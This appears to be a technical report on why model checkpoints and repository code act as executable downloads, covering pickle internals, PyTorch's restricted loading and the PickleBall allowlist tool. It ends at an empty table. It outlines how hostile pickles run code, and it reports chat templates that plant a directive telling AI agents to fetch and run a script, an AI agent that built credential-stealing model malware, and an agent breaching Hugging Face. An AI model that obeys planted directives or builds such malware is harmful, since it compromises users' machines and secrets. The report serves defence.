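# Model checkpoints and remote model code as executable downloads

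## What a model download contains and when it counts as executable

Developers who release an AI model for others to run publish it as a folder of files. Most users download that folder from a model hub, a public site that hosts such folders, and then load it with a library that turns the files into a working model in a program's memory. Often the download is only data. But files in some common formats, and some of the folders, let whoever made them choose code that runs on the computer that opens them. Security engineers call this arbitrary code execution, and it makes the download closer to software than to data.

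The best-known hub belongs to Hugging Face, a company that also maintains transformers, a widely used Python library for loading models. In December 2026 Hugging Face said the hub held over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small hosted apps. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the security researcher Düzgün scanned every public model repository on 26 November and counted 3,273,389. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports around 2.1 million in January. The two counts imply growth of roughly 3,600 repositories a day, too many for people to read.

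### The files in a repository

A model repository is a version-controlled folder. The hub keeps its past versions and identifies each version by a commit hash. For example, the repository for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes up 1.52 GB. One file, `model.safetensors`, accounts for about 99 percent of that. *Qwen3-0.6B (CI source mirror)*, a copy of the repository, lists the file at 1,503,300,328 bytes.

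The weights file stores the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, as tensors. A tensor is a rectangular array of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a list is a one-dimensional tensor and a table is a two-dimensional one. A simple layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *y = Wx + b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of them. The weights file contains *W* and *b* for each such layer, along with their names and shapes. The instruction to multiply by *W* and then add *b* is stored separately in the architecture code, the Python classes that define the layers and the order in which data passes through them.

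Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a page of the transformers documentation, describes the architecture as the model's skeleton and the checkpoint as a set of weights for it. For example, `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` is a checkpoint for BERT, an early language model architecture. A checkpoint file can also hold other saved objects, such as the state of a training run.

The other files are tiny by comparison. `config.json` (726 bytes) lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size. `generation_config.json` (239 bytes) stores default settings for producing text, such as how much randomness to use in picking the next word. About 13 MB is for the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered fragments, called tokens, that the model takes as input. According to Hugging Face's guide to these folders, `tokenizer.json` holds the vocabulary, while `tokenizer_config.json`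 holds the special tokens (markers for the start of a text, for example), the longest input the model accepts, and the name of the class that does the processing. Larger models split their weights across several files and include an index that maps each tensor to its file.

Chat models also need a chat template. A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user", but the model takes a single sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the template specifies how to format the conversation for a given model. Düzgün describes the template as a small program in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates, and notes that most formats store it in `tokenizer_config.json` or in its own file. A repository that contains no Python may therefore still include a limited program.

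Some repositories include Python code. Qwen3-0.6B has none because transformers already includes the code for its architecture. Siddiq and colleagues point out that early neural networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could describe completely, whereas newer ones often have parts that no existing class implements, such as an unusual attention mechanism or a new way of encoding each word's position. Unless the developer publishes the code for such a part with the weights, every user has to rewrite it by hand. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`, a Python file that defines the model's configuration class. Including code is a normal way to get a new design to users before the library's maintainers have added it.

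### What one load call does

Users rarely handle these files one by one. They write a line such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B")`, and the library does the rest.

The library first fetches the files or finds them in a local cache. It then reads `config.json` to learn which architecture to build. Its `model_type` entry corresponds to a Python implementation inside the installed library (jifengwu2k, 2026, *Hugging Face Model Repositories*). If the library has no such implementation, the configuration may contain another entry, `auto_map`, which names Python files in the repository and the classes to take from them. The library imports those files if the caller has set a trust flag that permits it.

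Next the library builds the model with random weights, reads the trained weights from disk and puts them in place. Newer versions build an empty skeleton first, which avoids holding two copies of the weights in memory. Reading the weights reverses serialization, which writes objects in a program's memory out as a string of bytes. According to Hugging Face, `from_pretrained` uses weights in the safetensors format if they are available, while the traditional format for PyTorch, the framework underneath most of these models, is Python's pickle. The one-line command doesn't specify a format, and the one the library reads depends in part on what the uploader put in the folder.

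### A test for executable downloads

This report calls a download executable if the author of the files can choose which code runs in the process that loads them. A process is a running program, together with the memory and permissions the operating system gives it.

Opening a photograph runs a lot of code, but the developers of the image viewer wrote all of it. The photographer controls only the pixels that the code processes, so a photograph fails the test. An installer passes because its purpose is to run its author's code, and people treat installers with some suspicion for that reason.

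A pickle checkpoint also counts as executable when it is read without restrictions, although it looks more like plain data. Reading a pickle means executing a list of instructions, which can call Python functions already on the machine. An attacker can therefore name a sufficiently powerful function and supply its arguments without putting any program code in the file. This is why the test is whether the file's author can choose what the machine runs, not whether the file contains code.

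A safetensors file does not count as executable. Hugging Face created the format to store weights in a form that could not execute code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and a file consists of a description of the tensors followed by the raw numbers. The uploader can choose which architecture code runs through the `model_type` entry in the accompanying configuration, but only from a list that the library's maintainers wrote for building neural networks. This choice does not make the file executable, just as a photographer's choice between two image formats does not make a photo executable.

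A repository that contains Python counts as executable once the caller permits the import, because the repository's author wrote the code that will run. This is true even if the weights in the same folder are safe. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a case in which the attacker's Python would run before the library read any weights, and in which a second model from the same account had no weights at all.

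"Executable" therefore describes a set of files together with a loader and its settings. DeepSeek-R1 gives its publisher control over a caller's loading process only if the caller allows the repository's Python. jifengwu2k describes runtimes that use the hub only to fetch the configuration, the safetensors weights and the tokenizer. These runtimes supply their own architecture code and do not run the Python in the repository. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in its release 2.6 version, recommends distributing weights and model code independently, but on the hubs one uploader commonly puts both in one folder, and users get both with one command.

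On a literal reading, a chat template counts as executable because the uploader writes it and the runtime executes it, but what it can access depends on the template engine. The C++ runtimes that Düzgün looked at use a restricted engine without Python, where a template can rearrange text but cannot access the operating system.

### Design, bugs and bad behaviour

People often use "malicious model" for any of several quite different problems, and the remedies differ.

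Pickle and repository Python run code by design. According to PyTorch's security policy, "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code", and the project does not consider this a vulnerability. If an unrestricted load of a hostile pickle runs an attacker's commands, the format is working as intended and the project will not patch it. TensorFlow takes the same position because its models are computation graphs, so the file holds operations as well as numbers. Users of either framework have to protect themselves by choosing another format, changing a setting or isolating the process.

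A bug in a parser can let a file run code even when the format is designed to prevent it. If an image decoder mishandles memory, a maliciously crafted photograph may take control of the decoder and so pass a test that it should fail. Model loaders have had similar bugs. *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a security advisory GitHub published in January 2026, describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode for reading pickle checkpoints. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run the attacker's code, and the advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch's policy had called this mode secure only "to our knowledge", and had said its attack surface was much larger than that of safetensors. Once the software is corrected, such files fail the test again, at least until someone finds another flaw.

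A model can also behave badly without running any code on the host. If someone tampered with its training data, its weights can encode a tendency to give harmful answers or to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. PyTorch's definition of untrusted models includes those built on data from unknown sources. This is sensible advice, but it uses "untrusted" for two unrelated dangers, code execution on the host and harmful model behavior. Neither a tensor-only format nor a sandbox around the load changes how the model behaves in use.

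Bad output can still lead to code execution if a person or an AI agent acts on it outside the loading process. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of them, the uploader had appended a Windows trojan to the model file after the last tensor, where loaders don't read, so loading the file did not start it. But the chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user copied and ran it. In another uploader's models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake directive for an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. These attacks used templates, but weights trained to print the same text would also work.

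### What an attacker gains, and who the attackers are

Code that runs while a model loads has the same privileges as any other local Python process, as Siddiq and colleagues write. (They also refer to "full system privileges", which is too strong unless the user loads the model as an administrator.) The code can read any files the user can read and any passwords and keys the process can access, and it can send them over the network if the process has a connection. On a laptop this might expose documents and saved logins, and on a company's model server it may well expose the credentials for other systems.

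ThreatRoundup relays a case, researched by the security company JFrog, that gives a fair idea of what attackers look for. On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a fake version of a small Llama model. Its code collected environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, where many operators keep passwords and keys. It also looked for the token that would identify the program to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It then saved what it found to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. When the agent tested the model, the code ran and leaked the agent's own OpenAI key and database credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. *ml security*, guidance from the data-processing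 project Apache Spark, advises restricting a model's access to the filesystem, the network and credentials, nearly all of which this payload used.

That attacker was a malicious uploader, the simplest kind. Siddiq and colleagues describe a typical version in which someone copies a harmless model, adds hostile code and republishes it as an improvement. Users defend themselves mostly by distrusting unfamiliar accounts. This fails when an attacker hijacks a trusted account and alters a popular repository, because the account's good name and the high download count make the altered model look safe.

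An attacker may also leave the repository alone and tamper with the download channel, such as a mirror site or a proxy between the hub and the user, or with files cached on disk. The published version stays clean, so inspecting it on the hub does not reveal the tampering, and a poisoned cache can keep running the attacker's code at each load without another download. The hub is also part of the channel, and in July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or its wider software supply chain.

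## Pickle checkpoints as programs

Python's pickle module can save almost any Python object to a file and restore it later. The module's manual page, Python's *pickle*, calls these steps pickling and unpickling. The pickle machine is the part of Python that carries out the instructions in the file.

### The pickle machine

The machine reads the file from the first byte. Each instruction is a one-byte code, sometimes followed by data such as a number or text. The machine keeps objects on a stack, where instructions add and remove them at the top, and in a memo, which is a set of numbered slots. One instruction copies the top of the stack into a slot, and another puts the contents of a slot back on the stack, which lets a pickle represent a single object that appears in two places. When the machine reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack to the program that asked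 for the load.

Most instructions build plain data. To rebuild the list `[1, 2]`, the machine puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, then the numbers 1 and 2. The next instruction moves everything above the marker into the list, and STOP returns the list. A pickle that contained only instructions like these would pose little risk, because loading it would only build data.

The current format has 68 instructions, and eleven of them go beyond plain data. They look up Python classes and functions, call them, or change the objects that result. These five matter most for model files. (A callable is a function or class that a program can call by name, and a tuple is a fixed sequence of values.)

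| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads a module name and an object name from the file, imports the module, and puts the named class or function on the stack |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same, but takes the two names from the stack |
| REDUCE | Takes a callable and a tuple of arguments from the stack, calls the one with the other, and puts the result on the stack |
| NEWOBJ | Takes a class and a tuple of arguments from the stack and creates a new instance of the class |
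| BUILD | Takes saved state from the stack and applies it to the object beneath |

GLOBAL is the older of the two import instructions, the other being STACK_GLOBAL. PyTorch's files still use GLOBAL because PyTorch defaults to version 2 of the pickle format, which dates from 2003, and STACK_GLOBAL first appeared in version 4.

To restore an ordinary object, the machine uses GLOBAL to find its class, NEWOBJ to create a blank instance and BUILD to fill in the saved attributes. It usually skips `__init__`, the method that normally sets up a new instance. The file contains the attributes and the class's name but not the class's code, so the computer that loads the file needs its own copy of the code. According to Python's documentation, this is deliberate, so that developers can fix bugs in a class and still load objects that an earlier version saved.

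### How a call gets into the file

Some objects can't be rebuilt from just a blank instance and a set of attributes. A tensor, for example, keeps its numbers in a block of memory that Python doesn't manage, and loading the tensor has to set up that block again. A class can therefore define a `__reduce__` method, which Python runs when saving an object and which returns a callable and a tuple of arguments. (It can also return saved state and a few other optional items.) Python writes the callable and arguments into the file, followed by a REDUCE instruction. On loading, the pickle machine calls the callable with those arguments and uses the result in place of the original object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tensor class whose `__reduce__` returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file to read.

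Python doesn't check that the callable has anything to do with the object. This class, for example, has no data at all:

```python
class Example:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (len, ("abc",))
```

`len` is Python's built-in length function. Saving an `Example` in version 2 of the format produces 38 bytes. The table lists the instructions in order but omits four that copy objects into the memo, because nothing in this file reads those copies back.

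| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes the format version | empty |
| GLOBAL `__builtin__ len` | Looks up `len` in the module of built-in functions | `len` |
| BINUNICODE `abc` | Adds the text | `len`, `"abc"` |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top object in a one-item tuple | `len`, `("abc",)` |
| REDUCE | Takes both objects, calls `len("abc")` and adds the result | `3` |
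| STOP | Returns the top object | empty |

Loading the file yields the number 3, not an instance of `Example`. The class's `__reduce__` method ran once, on the computer that saved the file, and pickle wrote only its return value to the file. The computer that loads the file doesn't need the class.

An attacker doesn't need such a class either, because anyone can write the bytes by hand. Python's documentation includes a hand-written pickle with the same structure as the example above, but with `len` replaced by a function that passes commands to the operating system. Loading it prints a greeting.

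### Why the call can reach any function

When the machine reaches a GLOBAL instruction, it passes the two names to a method called `find_class`, which imports the module if the program hasn't already done so and returns the object with that name. By default it accepts any name, so the file's author can choose an object from any module on the loading computer, including those in PyTorch and Python's standard library. The standard library comes with nearly every Python installation and has functions for deleting files, opening network connections and starting other programs.

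Besides calling existing functions, a pickle can run new code written by its author. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that a pickle can import `eval` and `exec`, built-in functions that run text as Python code. A pickle can hold text of any length, so one call is enough to run a whole program.

Hugging Face lists GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE as the instructions that pose a threat, but NEWOBJ and BUILD can also execute Python code. NEWOBJ runs the class's `__new__` method, and BUILD runs the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one. An import alone can also execute code, since Python runs a module's top-level statements the first time a program imports it.

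The pickle format is unsafe, although the pickle machine looks too weak on its own to do harm. It has no jumps, loops, conditional tests or arithmetic. It runs the instructions once, in order, so it can't take more steps than the file has bytes. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) notes that a reader might reasonably conclude that the machine is not Turing-complete, meaning that it can't express every possible computation, and wonder how the format could be unsafe.

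Restricting a language can make input safe only if every instruction stays within the restrictions. Pickle's REDUCE instruction doesn't, because it calls ordinary Python functions, which can loop, branch and access the network while the pickle machine waits for them to return. The machine goes through the file only once, which limits how many calls it can make itself but not what happens inside each call.

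JSON is a common text format for data. A JSON reader builds only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple types, and Python's documentation notes that reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create a code-execution vulnerability. However, JSON cannot by default represent an object of a class defined by a developer.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch's `torch.save` function has by default written an uncompressed zip archive, usually with the extension `.pt` or `.pth`. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists its contents. The pickle is a file called `data.pkl`. A folder called `data` holds the model's numbers in files named 0, 1, 2 and so on, which normally make up nearly all of the archive's size. Two tiny files record the format version and the byte order of the computer that saved the archive.

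The object in the pickle is usually a state dict, a dictionary that maps the name of each parameter, such as `l0.weight`, to a tensor. The tensor's numbers are in the `data` folder because PyTorch treats a tensor as two things. The storage is a flat run of numbers. The rest is a description of how to read them: an offset (where to start), a size (how many entries in each dimension) and a stride (how far to move for the next entry in each dimension). In a two-dimensional tensor, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is at position

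*offset + i · stride₀ + j · stride₁*

in the storage, counting everything from zero.

Two tensors can share one storage. In PyTorch's example, a storage holds the numbers 1 to 9, and one tensor covers all of them. A second tensor has offset 1, size 4 and stride 2, so it reads positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which hold 2, 4, 6 and 8. PyTorch saves the storage once and records both descriptions. After loading, doubling the second tensor also changes the first, just as it would have done before saving. (This can waste space. If someone saves five entries of a 999-number tensor, PyTorch writes all 999.)

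*03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS*, by adalkiran, traces a real load of a checkpoint of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and shows how the pickle combines these pieces. One of the checkpoint's tensors is `tok_embeddings.weight`, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The steps are as follows.

1. A GLOBAL instruction puts PyTorch's function `_rebuild_tensor_v2` on the stack.
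2. Further instructions build a tuple with five items: the word "storage", the type of number, the file name "0", the device "cpu" and the count 525,336,576.
3. An instruction called BINPERSID passes this tuple to a function that the loading program supplies. The function finds the file `0` in the `data` folder and returns the storage. Python's term for such a tuple is a persistent ID, a reference to an object outside the pickle.
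4. The next instructions add the offset, size and stride, along with a setting for whether training should adjust the tensor and an empty ordered dictionary.
5. REDUCE calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with all of these arguments.

The count equals 128,256 × 4,096, or one row of 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch._utils*, the rebuilding function creates an empty tensor of the right type and attaches it to the storage with the given offset, size and stride. The ordered dictionary is there only for backward compatibility, according to the same source. Pickle has no instruction for ordered dictionaries, so creating an empty one also takes a call. An ordinary checkpoint therefore makes about two calls per tensor.

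Harmless checkpoints need these calls because pickle's own instructions cover only Python's basic types, which don't include tensors. Pickle's designers couldn't foresee every class that other developers would write, so they let the file specify functions to build objects of other types.

Loading tensors alone requires far less power than this. The arguments to `_rebuild_tensor_v2` only describe the tensor, so a program can read them without calling anything. adalkiran's loader, written in Go, and ztensor, a Rust library, both read PyTorch files without Python. ztensor recognises the rebuilding calls in the pickle and extracts the tensor descriptions from them. Because these calls are predictable, a restricted loader can permit only a short list of callables.

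Legitimate checkpoints can also depart from this pattern. A developer can save a whole model instead of its state dict, and the pickle then names the class of the model and of every layer in it. PyTorch recommends saving the state dict, mainly because it is less likely to break when the code changes. PyTorch also saves tensors from certain specialised processors as NumPy arrays inside the pickle, in which case the archive may have no `data` folder.

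### Why checking the result comes too late

Checking that a loaded checkpoint is a dictionary of tensors, and discarding it if it isn't, doesn't prevent the calls in the file from running, because the machine makes them all before it returns the result. In the worked example, `len` ran at the REDUCE instruction, and the program couldn't inspect the result, 3, until after STOP.

A malicious pickle file can also produce a normal-looking result. The STOP instruction returns only the object on top of the stack, and another instruction discards objects from the stack. A file can therefore make a hostile call, discard the return value, and then rebuild a working model. The user gets the model they wanted, and a check of the returned object passes.

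A pickle file can run code even when loading it ends in an error. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, explains that unpickling interprets instructions as it reads them, without first checking that the whole file is valid. If the file breaks off halfway, the calls in the first half have already run by the time the load fails.

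Any useful check therefore has to come before or during the load. Python's documentation suggests signing pickles with HMAC, a method that computes a short code from the file and a secret key, so that the reader can detect tampering before unpickling. This works well for a company that reads back its own files, but it does little for someone who downloads a stranger's model, because they share no secret key with the stranger. Even a valid signature would show only that a key holder made the file, not that the file is harmless.

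The command `python -m pickle` displays a pickle's contents by loading the file, which executes its instructions. For untrusted files, Python's documentation recommends `pickletools`, which lists the instructions without executing them.

### What people knew, and when

Python's early documentation misjudged the danger of pickle. The 1999 manual for version 1.5.2 noted that pickle didn't save code, and counted this as an advantage because it "avoids the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". The manual overlooked that a pickle can call code already on the machine by name. *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module for Python versions* (Epler, 2002), a mailing-list post, quotes the passage and demonstrates an attack on versions up to 2.1.

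Python's *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), a bug report filed that October, said the manual didn't make the security implications clear. The developer Barry Warsaw rewrote the documentation in November. Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the manual for version 2.2, warned readers against unpickling strings from untrusted sources. It also described a safeguard: before calling a function, the unpickler checked that a developer had marked it as safe.

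Python's developers removed that safeguard in 2003. In *PEP 307*, the design document for the change, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the safeguard gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had done the long audit needed to show it worked, and bugs in version 2.2 made it easy to get around. They thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting one that nobody had examined. Guido van Rossum (2003), Python's creator, had put it more bluntly two weeks earlier in a mailing-list thread, *Support for graceful ZODB Class renaming*: "I don't think untrusted data should be unpickled, ever."

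The argument was sound about the old check, but removing the check left users with only a warning for protection, and many of them didn't absorb it. Willison (2009) linked to an explanation of how a pickle could run operating-system commands. In *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"*, nelhage (2011) described finding a project that unpickled untrusted data from the network. Few of the friends nelhage asked knew how easy such a service was to exploit.

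The best-known demonstration came that August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The abstract of Marco Slaviero's talk, Black Hat's *Sour Pickles* (2011), said that pickles were already known to be able to run arbitrary functions, but that the published exploits were only toy examples. According to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011), a summary from the firm behind the talk, it came with two tools for building malicious pickles and demonstrated flaws in a software library, a security product, web applications, peer-to-peer software and a version of Red Hat's Linux.

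PyTorch appeared in early 2017, more than five years after that talk, and still used pickle. Its predecessor, Torch, used the Lua language and a file format that its developers wrote from scratch. In a forum thread, *Is new serialization format documented?*, a PyTorch developer explained that pickle gave the project robust saving that followed Python's standards, but the project had less control over the format and Lua couldn't read the files.

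Pickle was a reasonable choice for researchers who saved and reloaded their own training runs, since Python's warning is about other people's files. Model hubs then made it routine to load other people's files, using the same command researchers already used for their own. Eleven years after Slaviero's talk, a talk by another speaker, *Backdooring Pickles: A decade only made things worse*, revisited the subject in relation to machine learning.

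Kellas and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle. Users downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. That total overstates how often anyone loads a pickle, since about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered the weights in safetensors. But more than 400 million were from repositories where pickle was the only format.

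### Other tools that use pickle

PyTorch isn't the only way to end up running a pickle. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, traced the loading functions of machine-learning libraries through their source code to see which ones eventually call pickle. They found five libraries:

- NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers
- Joblib, a general tool for saving Python objects
- PyTorch
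- TensorFlow, together with its companion Keras
- NeMo, a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia

Together, these libraries had 22 routes from a loading function to pickle. Each route unpacks, decompresses or decodes something first, so a file that doesn't look like a pickle can contain one. Joblib, for instance, accepts several kinds of compression. Liu and colleagues say this is partly because people used NumPy and Joblib to store models, which neither was designed for, and newer frameworks still have to read the old files.

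Specialised libraries add another layer. Kellas and colleagues cite flair, a library for analysing text. One of its models, which finds names in English sentences, has had more than a million downloads. To load it, a user calls flair's `SequenceTagger.load`, which calls PyTorch, which in turn calls pickle, so neither "pickle" nor "torch" appears in the line the user writes.

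## Loading a pickle checkpoint under restrictions

A restricted loader still executes the instructions in a pickle file, but it lets them use only the callables on an allowlist. If the file names any other callable, the loader stops with an error. The method protects users only if nothing on the list is dangerous and the loader enforces the list without mistakes. PyTorch's restricted mode has had at least two serious failures, both in the enforcement.

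### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A caller turns on the restricted mode, weights-only loading, by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. PyTorch then executes the file on its own pickle machine instead of Python's. This machine, implemented in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, handles 34 of pickle's 68 instructions in release 2.6 and raises an error on any other.

The biggest difference is in the GLOBAL instruction. Python's machine imports whatever module the file names. PyTorch's machine looks the name up in a dictionary of objects that PyTorch has already loaded. It imports nothing, so a file can't run a module's top-level code either. STACK_GLOBAL, which takes its names from the stack, is not among the 34 instructions. Every name a file can request is therefore visible in its bytes, and PyTorch can list the names without executing the file. (The list can miss types that the file builds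 along the way, such as some of NumPy's number types.)

The machine checks again when an instruction uses an object. It lets REDUCE call only functions on the allowlist, restricts NEWOBJ and BUILD to permitted classes, and rejects appends to anything that isn't a list.

Most of the default allowlist is PyTorch's own types for tensors, parameters, storages and number formats. It also has twelve functions for rebuilding tensors, including the `_rebuild_tensor_v2` of the Llama example, and another for rebuilding tensor subclasses. From outside PyTorch, it allows two dictionary types, sets, byte arrays, complex numbers and a function that encodes text as bytes. The developers left out NumPy's functions because, according to a comment in the source code, they don't control them. An earlier version of the list had ten rebuilding functions and no sets, byte arrays or complex numbers.

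Users can add functions and classes to the allowlist. `add_safe_globals` permits them for every later load in the same process, while `safe_globals` permits them only within one block of code. A checkpoint can call an allowlisted function with any arguments. Four modules stay forbidden whatever the user adds: `sys`, `os`, and the two modules behind `os` on Unix-like systems and on Windows. The ban does not cover `eval`, which can run any Python code. A file that references `eval` fails to load by default, but the error message includes instructions for allowlisting it "if you trust this class/function".

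PyTorch says the mode narrows the opportunities for remote code execution, but lists two limitations. The mode doesn't guard against denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory, and memory corruption "might still be possible". Even a successful load can return objects that cause problems later. The documentation's example is a tensor of positions that the user's code turns into a sparse tensor, which stores only nonzero entries. If the positions lie outside the sparse tensor's bounds, the program may read or write memory that doesn't belong to it. PyTorch documented these limitations in October 2025, about three years after it introduced the mode.

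### From option to default

The mode began as an option in PyTorch 1.13, released in late 2022. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the message that accompanied the change, presents it as a response to arbitrary code execution during unpickling. The developers left the option off by default, so for two years users got an unrestricted load unless they turned it on.

From version 2.4, PyTorch warned callers who hadn't chosen a setting that malicious pickle data could execute arbitrary code and that the default would change. *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*, a change to Microsoft's DeepSpeed library for training large models, quotes this warning and writes out the setting at each call. This removes the ambiguity, but a later change of default no longer affects those calls.

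The developers changed the default in the nightly builds in November 2024 and in regular releases starting with version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by mikaylagawarecki, calls the old default "inherently unsafe" and cites an incident in which an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance attacked large training runs, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints. Because the attacker was an insider, the case for restricted loading extends to files an organisation regards as its own. The announcement claims only that the change will "incrementally improve" safety.

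Plain state dicts load as before under the new default. A checkpoint with NumPy arrays or custom tensor classes needs additions to the allowlist. A checkpoint that contains a whole saved model fails, and for old files of this kind PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False`. The error message also offers this setting, as the first of two options. According to the message, loading this way "will likely succeed" but can lead to arbitrary code execution, so the setting should be used only for a file from a trusted source. PyTorch's security policy puts this more strongly, stating that loading an untrusted checkpoint this way "MUST never be done".

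The two pieces of advice are consistent, but users see the error message when they want the model to load, and they often can't tell why it didn't. A file with a harmless NumPy array and a file with a hostile call can produce messages that differ only in the name of the callable.

An operator who doesn't control the code can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to restrict every call to `torch.load`, including calls that specify an unrestricted load. A second variable removes the restriction, but only for calls that don't specify whether the load is restricted.

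### How users lose the restriction

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default allowlist prevents models from loading. Of the popular Hugging Face repositories they surveyed, 4,553 had models available only as pickle. They tried to list the callables in each file from the 1,500 most popular of these without executing it, and succeeded for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of those, or 15.4 percent, at least one model used a callable that weights-only loading blocks. Users downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study.

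Only 36 different callables caused all these refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers. Extending the allowlist modestly might therefore admit a large share of the refused models, if someone confirmed that the new entries were safe.

Library maintainers can stop the complaints more easily by turning the restriction off in their own code. Models for the text-analysis library flair use callables outside the default list, so its maintainers turned the restriction off in flair's loading function. A user who calls `SequenceTagger.load` therefore gets an unrestricted load on any version of PyTorch. Vanderbilt HIPLAB's *Fix*, a change to a copy of the speech library Coqui TTS, gives "PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility" as its reason for adding `weights_only=False` to both load calls in one function. A caller who asks that function for a restricted load gets an error because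 of how the code passes settings along.

Other projects have moved towards the restriction. *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, a change to ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models, adds the setting where it was missing. But on versions of PyTorch too old to have the setting, the code falls back to an unrestricted load.

NVD's *CVE-2026-31221 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar flaw in PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training code. In Lightning 2.6.0 and earlier, the `load_from_checkpoint` method calls `torch.load` without setting `weights_only=True`, so a malicious checkpoint can run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026), published on 12 May, rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

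By that description, the danger depends on which version of PyTorch is installed, and PyTorch and Lightning number their versions separately. If the code omits the setting, PyTorch versions before 2.6 load the checkpoint without restrictions and versions from 2.6 on restrict the load, unless something else in the program or its environment overrides the default. The same Lightning release could therefore be vulnerable on one machine and protected on another. Library authors who want the protection everywhere have to set the value explicitly and require a version of PyTorch that enforces it properly.

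### PickleBall: a policy for each library

A single allowlist has to serve every library that saves models through PyTorch. A short list blocks models from libraries like flair, while a long one gives attackers more to exploit. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, automatically generates a separate allowlist for each library.

The program that trained a particular model is usually not public, but the source code of the library that defines the model's classes is. A genuine model should need only the callables that rebuild objects of those classes, and PickleBall uses the library's source code to find them.

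1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method. If so, PickleBall permits the file to import and to call whatever callable that method returns. It then adds the types of the call's arguments and of any saved state to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import the class but not to call it. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.
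4. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process ends.

Kellas and colleagues use a small library as an illustration. Its class `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of class `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits its import and queues `Tensor` for analysis. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name, so PickleBall permits the pickle file to import and call that function. The file name is ordinary text and adds nothing to the policy. The finished policy permits two imports, `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor`, and one call, to `read_weights_to_tensor`.

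Separating imports from calls matters because the analysis often permits too much. A Python variable can hold different types of object, so a tool that reads the code without running it has to err on the side of permitting more. For sentence_transformers, a library that turns text into numerical representations, PickleBall's policy permitted 1,087 imports but only 61 calls. The test models used five of those imports and two of the calls. A file can still create a blank instance of an import-only class, but REDUCE can't call the class. Because the loader checks calls by name, it also prevents BUILD from renaming a callable to match a permitted one.

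The analysis can also permit too little, such as when a training program attaches an object that isn't in the model's class definition. PickleBall handles this through lazy enforcement. When a file imports something outside the policy, the loader replaces it with a stub and continues. The stub raises a security exception if anything calls or accesses it. A model with leftover training records that nobody uses can therefore load normally. The stubs also block attacks that hide a forbidden function in the returned model for the user's program to call later.

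### What the tests found

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious models from earlier studies of Hugging Face and built the other two to get past scanners. A benign model counted as a success if it loaded and produced the same output for a test input as after an ordinary load. They also ran two scanners on the same models. ModelScan searches the file for forbidden callables, and ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does.

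| Tool | Malicious models caught or blocked (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
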